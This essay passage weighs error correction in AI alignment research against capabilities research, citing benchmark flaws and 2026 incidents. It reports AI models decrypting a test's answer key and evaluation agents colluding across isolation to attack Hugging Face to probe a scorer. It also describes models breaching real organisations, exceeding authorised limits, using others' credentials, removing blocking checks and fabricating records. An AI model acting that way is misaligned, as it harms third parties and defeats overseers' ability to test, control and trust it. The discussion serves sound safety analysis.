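Correcting the estimate took just over two years, longer than refuting CCS or sparse autoencoders by experiment. In the meantime, companies trained some very large models on too little text. Researchers have since disagreed about what caused the original error, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that one of Hoffmann's own three estimates didn't fit the data well. Researchers could still see that Chinchilla was the better model without settling those disagreements.

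The other error concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The faulty tests lowered scores, but leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores. OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully.

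OpenAI itself had released the benchmark in 2024, after human experts had checked the problems. People found the faults because they could examine the failed solutions and see that some were right.

Models can also cheat on capabilities tests. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, then found and decrypted the answer key. Evaluation awareness is therefore a problem for both fields.

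These cases count against a large asymmetry between alignment and capabilities research at the level of single results. Capabilities claims can take as long to settle, and people can be just as wrong about what a benchmark measures. But the two fields differ in how errors come to light. Anyone who uses a model to write software will eventually notice whether the software works, regardless of the model's benchmark scores. Ordinary use also reveals some alignment failures, as it did when ChatGPT became sycophantic, but a model that behaved well only because it lacked an opportunity to do harm would look the same as a safe one.

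### Agent incidents and a shelved release

Some evidence came from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, supposedly isolated from one another. METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the company's incident report.

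At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency, these incidents went back to April.

The incidents show that people can verify serious misbehaviour by present models. Once investigators had the records, they could work out what the agents had done, and METR could check OpenAI's account from outside. But an evaluation is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. Here the evaluation itself caused the harm, and victims or investigators had to discover afterwards what had happened.

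They also complicate the claim about the final test. OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber capabilities test, which is supposed to be safe to run. So the difference in safety between the two fields may be smaller than Griffin suggests, though only because capabilities tests have become more dangerous.

In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is good evidence that alignment tests can produce results a company takes seriously, even when acting on them is expensive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes adversarial audits. Infobae reports that these caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records.

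A failed test is usually more convincing than a passed one. But all six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved worse in the test than in real use, which makes even a failure harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Astra might have stayed within its limits more often with real customers. The direct way to find out was to release it, and OpenAI had decided not to take that risk.
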